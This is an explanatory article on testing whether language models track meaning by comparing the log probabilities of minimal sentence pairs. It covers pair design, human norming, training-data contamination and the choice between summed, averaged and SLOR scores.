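# Minimal sentence pairs and log probabilities as a test of whether language models track meaning

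## Sentence probabilities and minimal pairs

"The teacher bought the laptop" describes an ordinary event, while "The laptop bought the teacher" uses the same words to describe something that could not happen. The sentences form a minimal pair because they differ only in the feature being tested, in this case which noun does the buying. Researchers use such pairs to test whether a language model is sensitive to meaning. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to whole sentences. Researchers compute the model's probability for each sentence in the pair and check which is higher, without having the model answer questions or write text. If the model consistently gives the sensible sentence the higher probability over hundreds of pairs, many researchers take that as evidence that it is sensitive to meaning, but others draw a weaker conclusion.

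The laptop pair comes from *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), a study of how much a system can learn about common events from text alone. People learn what teachers and laptops do partly by watching and taking part, whereas the models in this study had only descriptions to learn from. Swapping the nouns changes the role each one plays but keeps the vocabulary identical, so a model can't tell the sentences apart from the list of words alone. Models nearly always rank this kind of pair correctly, but they do less well on other kinds.

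### How a sentence gets its probability

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "probability", which a tokeniser (the program that splits the text) might divide into "prob" and "ability". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a sentence about Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". "Blue" and "clear" are likely next words, while "refrigerator" is very unlikely.

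The probability of a whole sentence follows by the chain rule, which multiplies these next-token probabilities together:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Strictly, one more factor belongs at the end, for the probability that the text stops there.

The product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Logs of numbers below one are negative, and a value nearer zero means a more probable sentence. Many papers instead report surprisal, the negative of the log probability, so a higher surprisal means a less expected word.

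The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each word counts as one token, and the logs are natural logs.

| Token | Probability | Log | Token | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.3 | The | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| teacher | 0.002 | −6.2 | laptop | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| bought | 0.005 | −5.3 | bought | 0.0002 | −8.5 |
| the | 0.2 | −1.6 | the | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| laptop | 0.002 | −6.2 | teacher | 0.001 | −6.9 |
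| . | 0.25 | −1.4 | . | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| **Whole sentence** | 1 in 10 billion | −23.0 | **Whole sentence** | 1 in 2 trillion | −28.3 |

The sensible sentence is 200 times as probable, a difference of 5.3 in log probability. More than half of that difference (3.2) arises at "bought", the word that makes the laptop the buyer in the other sentence. Another 0.7 arises one word earlier, because "The teacher" is a more common opening than "The laptop" in these made-up numbers. So even when two sentences contain the same words, their probabilities can differ for reasons unrelated to the event described.

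Sentence probabilities depend on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. Kauf and colleagues used only base models because they wanted to test what word prediction alone can teach. Several recent studies use token probabilities from instruction-tuned models, but these reflect both the original text and the later training.

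### Why researchers compare sentences in pairs

The ordinary sentence in the invented example has a probability of only one in ten billion. Each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long sentences get low probabilities whatever they mean. Uncommon words also lower the probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store". Both sentences are fine, but people talk about a man far more often than about anyone called Cordelia.

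No probability threshold can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Marvin and Linzen (2018) explain why in a footnote to *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so some of them must fall below any threshold.

Hu and colleagues measured how much this matters. They pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections, ignored any pairing, and scored them all with two base models, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Their measure of separation can be read as the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscores a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5. It never rose above 0.75, even when they adjusted the scores for length or word frequency. When they compared sentences within standard minimal pairs,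 the same models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly. Pairing therefore gives a moderate gain over the best adjusted scores.

Comparing sentences in pairs is more useful when an irrelevant factor, such as word frequency, has a large effect on log probability. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds BLiMP, a standard collection of pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule of English, with common, rare and very rare words. A pair with common words might be "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", while the very rare versions use words such as "enterprisers", "gasman" and "lugs". Across seven base models, log probability per word fell by an average of 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the expected sentence the higher score, fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and very rare versions.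 Rare words lower the scores of both sentences in a pair, so most of their effect cancels when the two scores are compared.

It cancels less well for some contrasts than for others. White and Arase found the clearest losses where the contrast depends on knowledge about a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object or whether a noun names something alive. Contrasts marked by a visible word ending, such as "book" against "books", held steady. This is a concern for tests of meaning, because knowing that a laptop can't buy things is also knowledge about particular words.

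A comparison can also go wrong because the two sentences say different things. Hu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of comparing "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model might assign the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability because its content is much more common, which would reveal little about the model's grasp of grammar. They found a real case with GPT-2, which gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Texts seldom mention more than one moon. Researchers studying grammar can reduce this interference by keeping the content as constant as possible. Tests of meaning instead keep both sentences grammatical and vary the content.

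### What "meaning" stands for in these tests

In these tests, "meaning" most often stands for plausibility, or how likely people judge the described event to be in the real world. Kauf and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 7 and compared the models' rankings with theirs. Some of their swapped sentences describe impossible events, like the laptop buying the teacher. Others describe events that are merely unlikely, like "The boy tutored the nanny". In another set only one noun changes, so that an actor wins either an award or a battle. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the verb to test whether a model has learned what verbs mean. Plausibility is a fact about the world at least as much as about language. "The boy tutored the nanny" is meaningful, and a reader who understood it completely would still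 think it less likely than "The nanny tutored the boy".

Other tests measure whether a sentence fits what came before it. The researcher computes the log probability of each sentence given an earlier one, written log P(s | C), where C is the context. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, built 282 pairs that differ only in which word carries the stress, marked with capitals, italics and the like. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Out of context, both sentences are fine. All 17 models in the study, which were instruction-tuned and ranged from 600 million to 35 billion parameters, scored above chance. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the items carry some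 bias, but accuracy was much higher with the contexts.

The remaining sense of meaning is what a logical word or a grammatical pattern implies. Some of Pasternak's pairs test "only". Suppose a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. Then it only serves drinks at the BAR, but it does not follow that it only serves DRINKS at the bar, since it may also serve food there. To see this, the reader has to know that "only" rules out alternatives to the stressed word, and knowing about pubs is not enough.

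A construction is a grammatical pattern with a meaning of its own. For example, "She can't lift the chair, let alone the piano" implies that the piano is harder to lift. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tests this family of constructions by measuring the probability a model assigns to a follow-up sentence that the construction entails. A good model assigns a high probability to "The piano is harder to lift" even without the construction, because pianos are heavy. The study therefore measures how much the construction adds to the follow-up's probability beyond what world knowledge already gives it.

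A model might do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it could learn from text that laptops don't buy things but still miss the effect of "only". A single accuracy figure for "meaning" would hide this difference.

### Where the method came from

Linguists compared sentences in this way long before there were neural networks to test. Native speakers' judgments of which sentences are acceptable have been the main behavioural evidence in generative linguistics, and a close pair isolates the rule in question. In 1957 Noam Chomsky warned that a highly improbable sentence can still be grammatical. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical even though the same words in reverse order are not.

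The modern tests began with agreement between subject and verb. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, studied LSTMs, a type of neural network then standard for text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned the rule should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. On sentences from Wikipedia, their language model chose the wrong verb form 6.78% of the time, compared with 0.83% for a network trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. On the hardest sentences, with several misleading nouns between subject and verb, the language model did worse than chance. They concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to teach the rule. Later models overturned that conclusion, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in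 Language Models* (November 2026) included agreement only as a control, because current models already handle it well.

Marvin and Linzen moved from single verbs to whole sentences, using about 350,000 pairs generated from templates. For "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", it is enough to compare the probabilities of the verb, the critical word that makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" are harder to score by comparing a single word, because they differ at the first word but the second sentence becomes ungrammatical only at "ever". Comparing the probabilities of the complete sentences works for both cases. Marvin and Linzen also used separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects, which excluded combinations like "the apple laughs" and kept every sentence reasonably plausible.

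Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) turned the approach into a standard benchmark with *BLiMP*, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 generated pairs each. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a typical example, in which Craig explores either "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores". GPT-2 ranked 81.5% of the pairs correctly, and individual people 88.6%. A model that only counts five-word sequences ranked 61.2% correctly, so most of the contrasts depend on more than which words tend to appear next to each other. GPT-2 was weaker on some of the sets closest to meaning. On quantifiers such as "at most", it scored 71.3%, while people scored 86.6%.

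*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for often producing sentences with implausible content. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded that this sometimes happens ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that it does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. The format has still spread, and one successor, MultiBLiMP, covers 101 languages.

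An early test of meaning by sentence probability came from artificial intelligence research on common sense. Winograd schemas are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, named after Terry Winograd, who drew attention to such cases in 1972. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to score the two resulting sentences. A combination of 14 models got 63.7% of 273 puzzles right, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system and 50% for guessing. About two percentage points of that score came from models that Trinh and Le had trained on web documents chosen for their overlap with the puzzles' wording, though not with the answers.

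Trinh and Le also looked at where in the sentence the two probabilities differed most. In 97 of 133 puzzles, the word that decides the answer, such as "big", was among the two words with the largest probability ratios, and they took this as a sign of a good grasp of common sense. Within months, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018) objected that no method that learns from data could be a serious model of the reasoning these puzzles require.

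Language models beat the puzzles, as the title of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) indicates, but the debate over what their scores meant continued. Kauf and colleagues cite later work in which models with high accuracy on tests of world knowledge performed at chance once the researchers properly controlled for which words tend to occur together.

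## Building pairs that differ in one feature of meaning

A difference in probability between two sentences is evidence about meaning only if they differ in nothing else that could produce it. No design removes every such confound, so researchers have to decide which ones they can accept.

### Five designs

The laptop pair swaps the two participants. Kauf and colleagues used 391 items of this kind, adapted from an earlier experiment. In 128, a person acts on a thing, and in 129, a person acts on another person, as with the nanny and the boy. The other 134 are controls in which either order is plausible, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback.

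A swap matches the two sentences in length and word frequency, but a model may still give one opening a higher probability than the other. Passive versions help check for this. "The laptop was bought by the teacher" is sensible and opens with the laptop, so a model that only favoured openings about people would wrongly give "The teacher was bought by the laptop" a higher probability.

Another drawback of swapping a person with a thing is that a model could reject the resulting sentence without knowing much about either. "The laptop bought the teacher" is an animacy violation because it gives a lifeless thing a role only a living being can fill. A model could reject it by learning which kinds of noun go before "bought". Swapping two people avoids this problem, but the reversed event is then usually unlikely rather than impossible.

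Swaps also work best in short sentences. *ALEE* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), includes a long sentence about tidal forces between galaxies. In the role-swapped version, a tide looks at effects and a team forces dark matter "to darken". The benchmark counts this as a valid pair because the roles have changed, even though nearly everything else has changed too.

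Replacing one word changes a sentence's content but keeps its word order. In the 395 award-and-battle pairs, everything before the last noun is identical, so any difference in score must come from that noun or what follows it. Both nouns are inanimate and people do win battles, so checking the noun against the verb isn't enough to detect the oddity, which comes from the combination of actor, winning and battle. But the two sentences no longer contain the same words, and "award" and "battle" may differ in frequency, number of tokens and how often they appear near "actor". That last difference is hard to remove, since texts mention actors and awards together partly because actors win awards.

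The replaced word can also be the verb. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* builds such pairs from text held back from training. Because a model trained on one small collection might learn quirks of that collection rather than what verbs mean, the study also tests models on pairs made from a different collection.

A third design keeps the test sentence the same and changes the context before it. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 such items from an experiment on human readers. "The girl had a little beak" is odd after a sentence about Anna being a cute child, but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". The test compares the probability of the same words in both contexts, so the effects of their frequency, length and tokenisation cancel exactly. However, the contexts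 still differ, and only one mentions a bird. A model that made bird words more likely after "canary" would pass without inferring that the beak is part of a costume.

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, tighten this design by pairing the contexts and the test sentences. Ali faces a piano and turns either left or right, and the test sentence then puts the piano either to the right of Ali or to the left. Each context fits one test sentence and not the other:

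P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the contexts, and T₁ and T₂ are the test sentences that fit them. A model gets half a point for each inequality it satisfies. A model that favours the same context for both test sentences satisfies only one. Ivanova and colleagues chose this format partly because a model can get many single-sentence pairs right from memory. For example, "The fox chased the rabbit" is more common than its reverse.

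In the fourth design, the sentence under test comes first, and the pair consists of two possible follow-ups. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests nine constructions this way. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", the correct follow-up is that helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa, and the incorrect one swaps the names. A model can't use world knowledge to choose between them, because the names give no clue about who is harder to help. But it could still choose correctly by always preferring the follow-up that starts with the most recent name. Oba and Sugawara therefore add a version about who is easier to help, which reverses the correct order, and another that swaps the names in the first sentence.

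The last design crosses several factors. Typical events are nearly always possible, and the words that describe them tend to be related to their context, meaning that they belong to the same topic. In most pairs these three properties point the same way, so a correct choice doesn't reveal which one the model used. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separate them with five endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

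| Ending | Possible | Typical | Related to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

"Doctor" makes the event possible and typical and is related to the rest of the sentence, while "stamp" does none of these, so comparing them is an easy test. A model that relies on topic will choose wrongly between "guest", which makes the event possible but is unrelated, and "medication", which is related but makes the event impossible. The set can't include every combination of the three properties, because an impossible event is never typical.

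All the impossible endings in that study are animacy violations. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) instead uses 70 items whose endings become steadily stranger. In one item, someone bakes a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. Baking a cake inside a freezer would break a law of physics, while baking one inside a sigh makes no sense because a sigh can't have an inside.

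### Where the sentences come from

Many items come from experiments on human readers. Psycholinguists wrote them carefully and often collected ratings for them, and a new study can reuse both. But the sets are small. Michaelov and colleagues had 154 English pairs per comparison and only 57 in Mandarin, and the smallest set that Kauf and colleagues used had 38. Items designed for one question can also be less useful for another. One older experiment asked whether a camper could fill a sweater with clothes, leaves or water to make a pillow, and its designers balanced how related the possible and impossible options were to the context. That suited their question, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that it leaves few cases in which relatedness would mislead a model.

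Templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills from word lists, produce far more pairs. Ivanova and colleagues filled 880 templates five times each to get about 4,400 items. They restricted which words could fill each blank, so that, for example, only objects that can bounce appeared in a sentence about bouncing. Some items were still odd. In one, the cooler is inside the car and Chao cannot see it, even though a cooler is large and cars have windows. The choice of words also affected the scores, and accuracy for two of the models varied by seven points across the five versions.

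Carelessly made templates can cause worse problems. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (*RuBLiMP*, 2024) inspected an older set of Russian grammar pairs built from translated templates. They judged 20% of the pairs implausible and found that another 15% failed to isolate the rule under test. The set's 40,100 grammatical sentences contained only 126 distinct tokens. Liu, Shen and colleagues (*ZhoBLiMP*, 2024) report a similar problem with a Chinese set, which used a word list translated from English and contained unnatural sentences. For the ZhoBLiMP set, eight linguists extracted the pairs and wrote the grammar rules, and the templates and vocabulary took about two months.

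Taktasheva and colleagues instead edited real Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news and books. A program analysed each sentence's grammar and then applied rules written by experts, producing 45,000 pairs with a far richer vocabulary. But Russian has flexible word order and many ambiguous word forms, so an edit meant to make a sentence unacceptable often fails to do so. They had to restrict the rules to cases they could control. Using real text also increases the risk that the models were trained on it.

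Language models can now write the items too. Oba and Sugawara had a GPT-5 model fill the blanks in their templates, then filtered and inspected the results to get 43,000 pairs. This method produces varied and natural sentences with little effort. Ivanova and colleagues decided against it because it can introduce confounds that inflate models' scores. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, and other models trained on similar data may assign that text high probability as well. This would matter most if a model wrote the sensible sentences and a program altered them to make the ones that aren't sensible. It matters less for the names in Oba and Sugawara's items, because the same names appear in both follow-ups.

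### Checking the pairs with human raters

Researchers ask other people to rate how plausible the sentences are, because the designer's judgment alone isn't enough. This is called norming. For the swapped-role sentences, Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They divided the sentences into 32 lists so that no list contained two versions of the same item. Raters scored each sentence from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible), with "plausible" defined as "likely to occur in the real world".

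To be kept, a rater had to:

- report being in the United States;
- report native English and complete two sentences acceptably;
- leave fewer than 20% of the answers blank;
- follow instructions such as selecting the leftmost option;
- rate the sensible person-and-thing sentences at least one point above the senseless ones.

These rules left 658 people, about two thirds of those recruited. Each sentence had between 18 and 27 ratings, with an average of 22.9.

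The last rule filtered raters by their answers on the test items, since someone who finds a laptop buying a teacher about as plausible as a teacher buying a laptop probably isn't reading the sentences. But the perfect human score on the person-and-thing pairs is partly due to this rule, because it removed anyone who didn't separate the two kinds of sentence. The human score of 95% on the person-and-person pairs is better evidence, since the rule didn't use those answers.

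Kauf and colleagues dropped this rule and the sentence-completion check for their small third set, which has pairs such as a cop arresting a criminal and the reverse. They kept 96 of 100 raters, and the sensible sentence still had the higher average rating in every pair, so the filter seems unnecessary, at least for clear pairs.

The wording of the rating question also matters. For the award-and-battle pairs, raters judged how common it is for an actor to win an award, from "very atypical" to "very typical". An event can be uncommon and still plausible, so these ratings aren't interchangeable with the other ratings.

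The number of raters a study needs depends on what it measures. Oba and Sugawara used three per item, which is reasonable when people only have to choose the better of two follow-ups. Measuring how much more plausible one sentence is than another requires more raters. If individual ratings of a sentence typically vary by 1.5 points around their average, the average from 23 raters is uncertain by about 0.3 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.4.

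That uncertainty matters when raters disagree with the intended label. Kauf and colleagues had labelled "The orderly assisted the dentist" as the plausible sentence, but raters slightly preferred the dentist assisting the orderly. The gap was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference, or about two thirds of a point on the original scale. The gap may be noise or the label may be wrong, so a model that gives the raters' version a higher probability hasn't clearly made a mistake. Kauf and colleagues kept such pairs in the main score and marked them in their analysis of errors. Dropping them, or reporting accuracy separately for pairs with a large rating gap, would make the main score easier to interpret.

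Raters' judgments shouldn't always override the researchers' labels, though. In one item from Ivanova and colleagues, a bakery is north of Chao, Chao turns around, and the bakery is then south of Chao. Many raters accepted this, but turning around doesn't change the bakery's compass direction. The researchers were right to keep their own label, because the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion. But if "plausible" means what people judge likely, their ratings are the standard for plausibility, and a label that contradicts them needs to change.

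Ivanova and colleagues recruited 1,262 people and excluded those whose answers had a correlation below 0.3 with everyone else's. This removes careless people, but it can also remove thoughtful people who disagree with the rest, and it makes the remaining raters look somewhat more unanimous than the public is.

Some categories are hard to agree on. When Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the endings in *Shades of Zero*, the answers matched the intended label on 96% of "probable" trials but only 55% of "improbable" and 63% of "impossible" ones. More than a third of the answers to the improbable items were "probable". Baking a cake in an airfryer, for example, was meant to be improbable, but plenty of people do it. The item still works in a minimal pair, which only requires that an airfryer be less likely than an oven. But a claim about how models treat "improbable events" depends on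 which events count as improbable, and people often disagreed with the labels.

Overall averages can hide such problems. In Oba and Sugawara's check of 896 items, the majority of raters chose the intended follow-up for 96.65% of the items, but for only 67.86% of those testing the conative, as in "kicked at the ball", which is supposed to leave it unclear whether the foot made contact. A model that scores 70% on the conative items may be doing as well as people.

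### Repairing a flawed pair

In one swapped-role item, a milliner (a hatmaker) adorns a fedora. The swapped version, in which the fedora adorns the milliner, was meant to be senseless, but a hat can adorn its wearer. Raters put the two sentences 0.45 apart, compared with an average of 0.78 for person-and-thing pairs. "Milliner" is also a rare word. Another item spells "tour guide" as "tour-guide", and Kauf and colleagues suspected that this spelling confused the models.

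The first version of the invented pair below has faults like these. The pair is meant to test whether a model gives a higher probability to a word for a living being than to a word for an object in a role that requires a living being.

| Change | Sensible sentence | Senseless sentence | Confound removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The milliner adorns the fedora. | The sewing-scissors adorns the fedora. | |
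| Past tense | The milliner adorned the fedora. | The sewing-scissors adorned the fedora. | Grammaticality |
| New verb | The milliner bought the fedora. | The sewing-scissors bought the fedora. | Figurative or decorative reading |
| Common nouns | The teacher bought the hat. | The sewing-scissors bought the hat. | Rare words in the sensible sentence |
| Single short noun | The teacher bought the hat. | The engine bought the hat. | Length and tokenisation |
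| Noun moved to the end | The hat was bought by the teacher. | The hat was bought by the engine. | Different openings |

The first draft contains a grammatical error, because "scissors" is plural and "adorns" is singular. A program that fills a template can easily make this error. A model could then choose the correct sentence by tracking agreement, without tracking what "scissors" means. Putting the verb in the past tense removes the problem, because English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" don't change with the number of the subject.

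The second change deals with meaning. Scissors can adorn a hat if somebody pins them to it, but they can't literally buy one. Figurative readings are harder to rule out completely, which is one reason to have people rate the finished pair.

The draft's rare word, "milliner," had the opposite effect. It lowers the score of the sensible sentence, so a model that tracks the difference in meaning might still score the wrong sentence higher. Opposing confounds don't reliably cancel, and an average across many pairs can hide both even when it is roughly correct. "Teacher" and "engine" are both common, but a researcher would still check their counts in a large body of text. Michaelov and colleagues found that the frequency of each critical word affected models' accuracy, even after accounting for relatedness and typicality.

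"Sewing-scissors" is longer than "teacher" and takes more tokens, which lowers the score of the senseless sentence. Even words of equal length can be split into tokens differently. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) measured how the probability a model gives a string changes when the tokeniser splits it instead of keeping it whole. Ideally this would make no difference, but it did in the models tested, and the effect didn't seem to shrink during training even in the largest. The safest choice is therefore a pair of nouns that each take one token in every model under test.

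Moving the noun to the end makes the two sentences identical up to the critical word, but it can also give the senseless sentence a sensible reading. If the senseless noun were "window", "bought by the window" could describe where the purchase happened. "The hat was bought by the engine" could also be the start of a sentence about an engine driver. Michaelov and colleagues reduced this second problem by adding a full stop to every sentence, so that the score includes the probability that the sentence ends there.

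The repaired pair still doesn't control for relatedness, because "teacher" may appear near words about hats or purchases more often than "engine" does. The researcher would need to match the two nouns on relatedness or cross relatedness with possibility, as in the table of endings above.

### Test items in the training data

Even a well-built pair is less useful if it was in the model's training data. Published test sets are on public websites, and papers often reprint the same examples. The laptop pair has appeared in several of the papers discussed here, so it is probably the least reliable item in its set. Training on a list of pairs wouldn't necessarily help a model, since the list contains both sentences, but training on a paper that explains which one is plausible might.

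A simple check is to remove the printed examples and see whether the result holds. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) did this for an experiment on whether made-up words such as "maluma" sound round. The pattern held in both models tested after six of the 20 words were dropped. The result therefore doesn't depend on the famous examples, but it could still depend on a leaked copy of the full list.

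Researchers with access to the training text can search it directly. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) looked for passages from five reading experiments in two training collections, the larger of about 300 billion tokens, in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*. The only passages that appeared in full in both collections came from one experiment, and most of these appeared fewer than ten times in each. The researchers then deliberately leaked the passages by training models further on them. This distorted the results, more so for larger models, so finding no distortion in a small model is only limited evidence that a large model's results are undistorted.

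Their method suits long passages better than minimal pairs. For their own clean training data, they allowed overlaps of up to 11 tokens, which is longer than "The teacher bought the laptop." A match that short may just mean that somebody else wrote the same ordinary sentence. The method also misses paraphrases.

When the training text isn't available, a model's own probabilities can suggest whether it has seen a sentence before. Taktasheva and colleagues took the least probable tokens in each grammatical sentence and averaged their log probabilities. If even those tokens were unusually easy for a model to predict, they treated the sentence as one the model had seen. They removed a pair if this happened with any of their 25 models. With the setting they chose, accuracy was on average 6.9 points lower than on unfiltered pairs. Some of that drop may reflect memorised sentences, but the researchers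 acknowledge that the filter also tends to keep sentences with rare words, which are harder anyway. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much memorisation had raised accuracy.

Keeping test items out of training data is easier than detecting whether a model has already seen them. Ivanova and colleagues put their items behind an access form and their templates in password-protected files, so that programs collecting web text can't pick them up. Anyone who trains a model on the items agrees to report it. Researchers can also use the templates to generate new items with different names and objects, or with made-up words in place of the objects. Having memorised the published sentences would then help a model much less, though it could still have learned the templates.

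## Turning token probabilities into a score for each sentence

A model gives a log probability for each token, so comparing two sentences requires combining these values into one score per sentence. If both sentences contain the same tokens in a different order, as in the laptop pair, most ways of combining the values give the same sentence the higher score. The choice of method can change which sentence scores higher when the two differ in length or vocabulary.

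### Sums and averages

The simplest score is the sum of the token log probabilities, log P(s), which Kauf and colleagues used for all their models that read from left to right. Because every extra token lowers the sum, other researchers divide it by the number of tokens, n, to get the mean:

mean(s) = log P(s) / n

In the invented pair "The chef peeled the potato" and "The chef peeled the souvenir", suppose "potato" is one token, "souvenir" is three ("so", "uven", "ir"), and the other words and the full stop contribute −18 to each sentence's log probability.

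| | Last noun | Sum | Tokens | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | −6 | **−24** | 6 | −4.0 |
| Senseless | −9.6, −0.3, −0.1 | −28 | 8 | **−3.5** |

The sensible sentence has the higher sum, but the senseless one has the higher mean, so the sum gives the better answer here. The first piece of "souvenir", "so", is very unexpected as the start of something a chef peels. Once it has appeared, the last two pieces are easy to predict, and they pull the mean up. A mean can therefore favour a word just because the tokeniser splits it.

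In other pairs, the sum is the unfair score. Liu and colleagues used the mean for their Chinese grammar pairs because some of the sentences differ in length. For example, one grammatical sentence means "He is a driver", and its ungrammatical partner leaves out the verb. The sum penalizes the correct sentence for including a verb it needs. When both sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean always favor the same one.

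### Scoring only part of the sentence

If two sentences are identical up to the critical word, a researcher can compare that word alone:

word(s) = log P(critical word | everything before it)

This leaves out chance differences later in the sentence, but it also leaves out any later word whose probability reflects the oddity. For models that fill in hidden words, Kauf and colleagues tried scoring only the last word or only the verb, and found that the score for the whole sentence was a more robust indicator of event knowledge.

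When a test puts a context C before a target sentence T, the score usually covers the target's tokens only:

log P(T | C) = log P(C followed by T) − log P(C)

If two targets follow the same context, subtracting the context's log probability from each sentence's total doesn't change how the targets compare. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) rely on this in *BEAR* to test factual knowledge. They complete "The capital of Uganda is" with Kampala, Thimphu, Buenos Aires or Bandar Seri Begawan and rank the four sentences by their summed token log probabilities. Because the opening is the same, this also ranks the answers by their log probabilities given that opening.

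Scores for single words have a problem that many studies overlooked. The tokenisers of the GPT models and several others mark where a word begins, usually with a space attached to its first token, but not where it ends. If a tokeniser splits "engineer" into "engine" and "er", the probability of the token "engine" in "The hat was bought by the engine", from the repaired pair above, includes the cases where "er" comes next. Because an engineer is a plausible buyer of a hat, the word "engine" gets too high a score.

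Pimentel and Meister derive a correction:

P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × B(after the word) / B(before the word)

B is the probability that the next token starts a new word or that the text ends. Suppose the model gives the token "engine" a probability of 0.004 and "teacher" 0.002, so the senseless sentence scores higher. If "er" follows "engine" 95% of the time, B after "engine" is 0.05. If B is 0.95 after "teacher" and close to 1 before the noun, the corrected probabilities are about 0.0002 for "engine" and 0.0019 for "teacher", and the sensible sentence scores much higher.

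Oh and Schuler prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) that the uncorrected values can add up to more than one, so they aren't valid word probabilities. In the hat example, the probability of "engineer" would count twice, once as its own word and once as part of "engine".

This error mostly cancels when log probabilities are summed over a whole sentence. The B after one word equals the B before the next, so multiplying the word probabilities together cancels every B except the first and last. Adding a full stop removes most of the remaining error, because "engine" followed by a full stop can't be the start of "engineer".

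Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier analyses of reading times and word lengths with corrected values. The measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same. This is reassuring for averages over thousands of words, but in a set of 57 pairs, a few words like "engine" could shift the accuracy by several points.

### Correcting for rare words

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, adjusts for both length and word frequency:

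SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / n

U(s) is the sentence's unigram probability, the product of its tokens' relative frequencies regardless of context. Subtracting log U(s) compensates for the penalty on rare words. In an example from *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018), this means a sentence about Tuvalu need not score lower than an equally fluent one about France.

Suppose the sensible sentence in a pair contains a rare word and has a log probability of −26, while the senseless one has −25. The senseless sentence scores higher on summed log probability. Both sentences have five tokens, and their unigram log probabilities are −50 and −47 respectively. The SLOR scores are then (−26 + 50)/5 = 4.8 for the sensible sentence and (−25 + 47)/5 = 4.4 for the senseless one, which reverses the ranking. SLOR could not change the ranking for the laptop pair, because both sentences have the same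 tokens and so the same U(s) and n.

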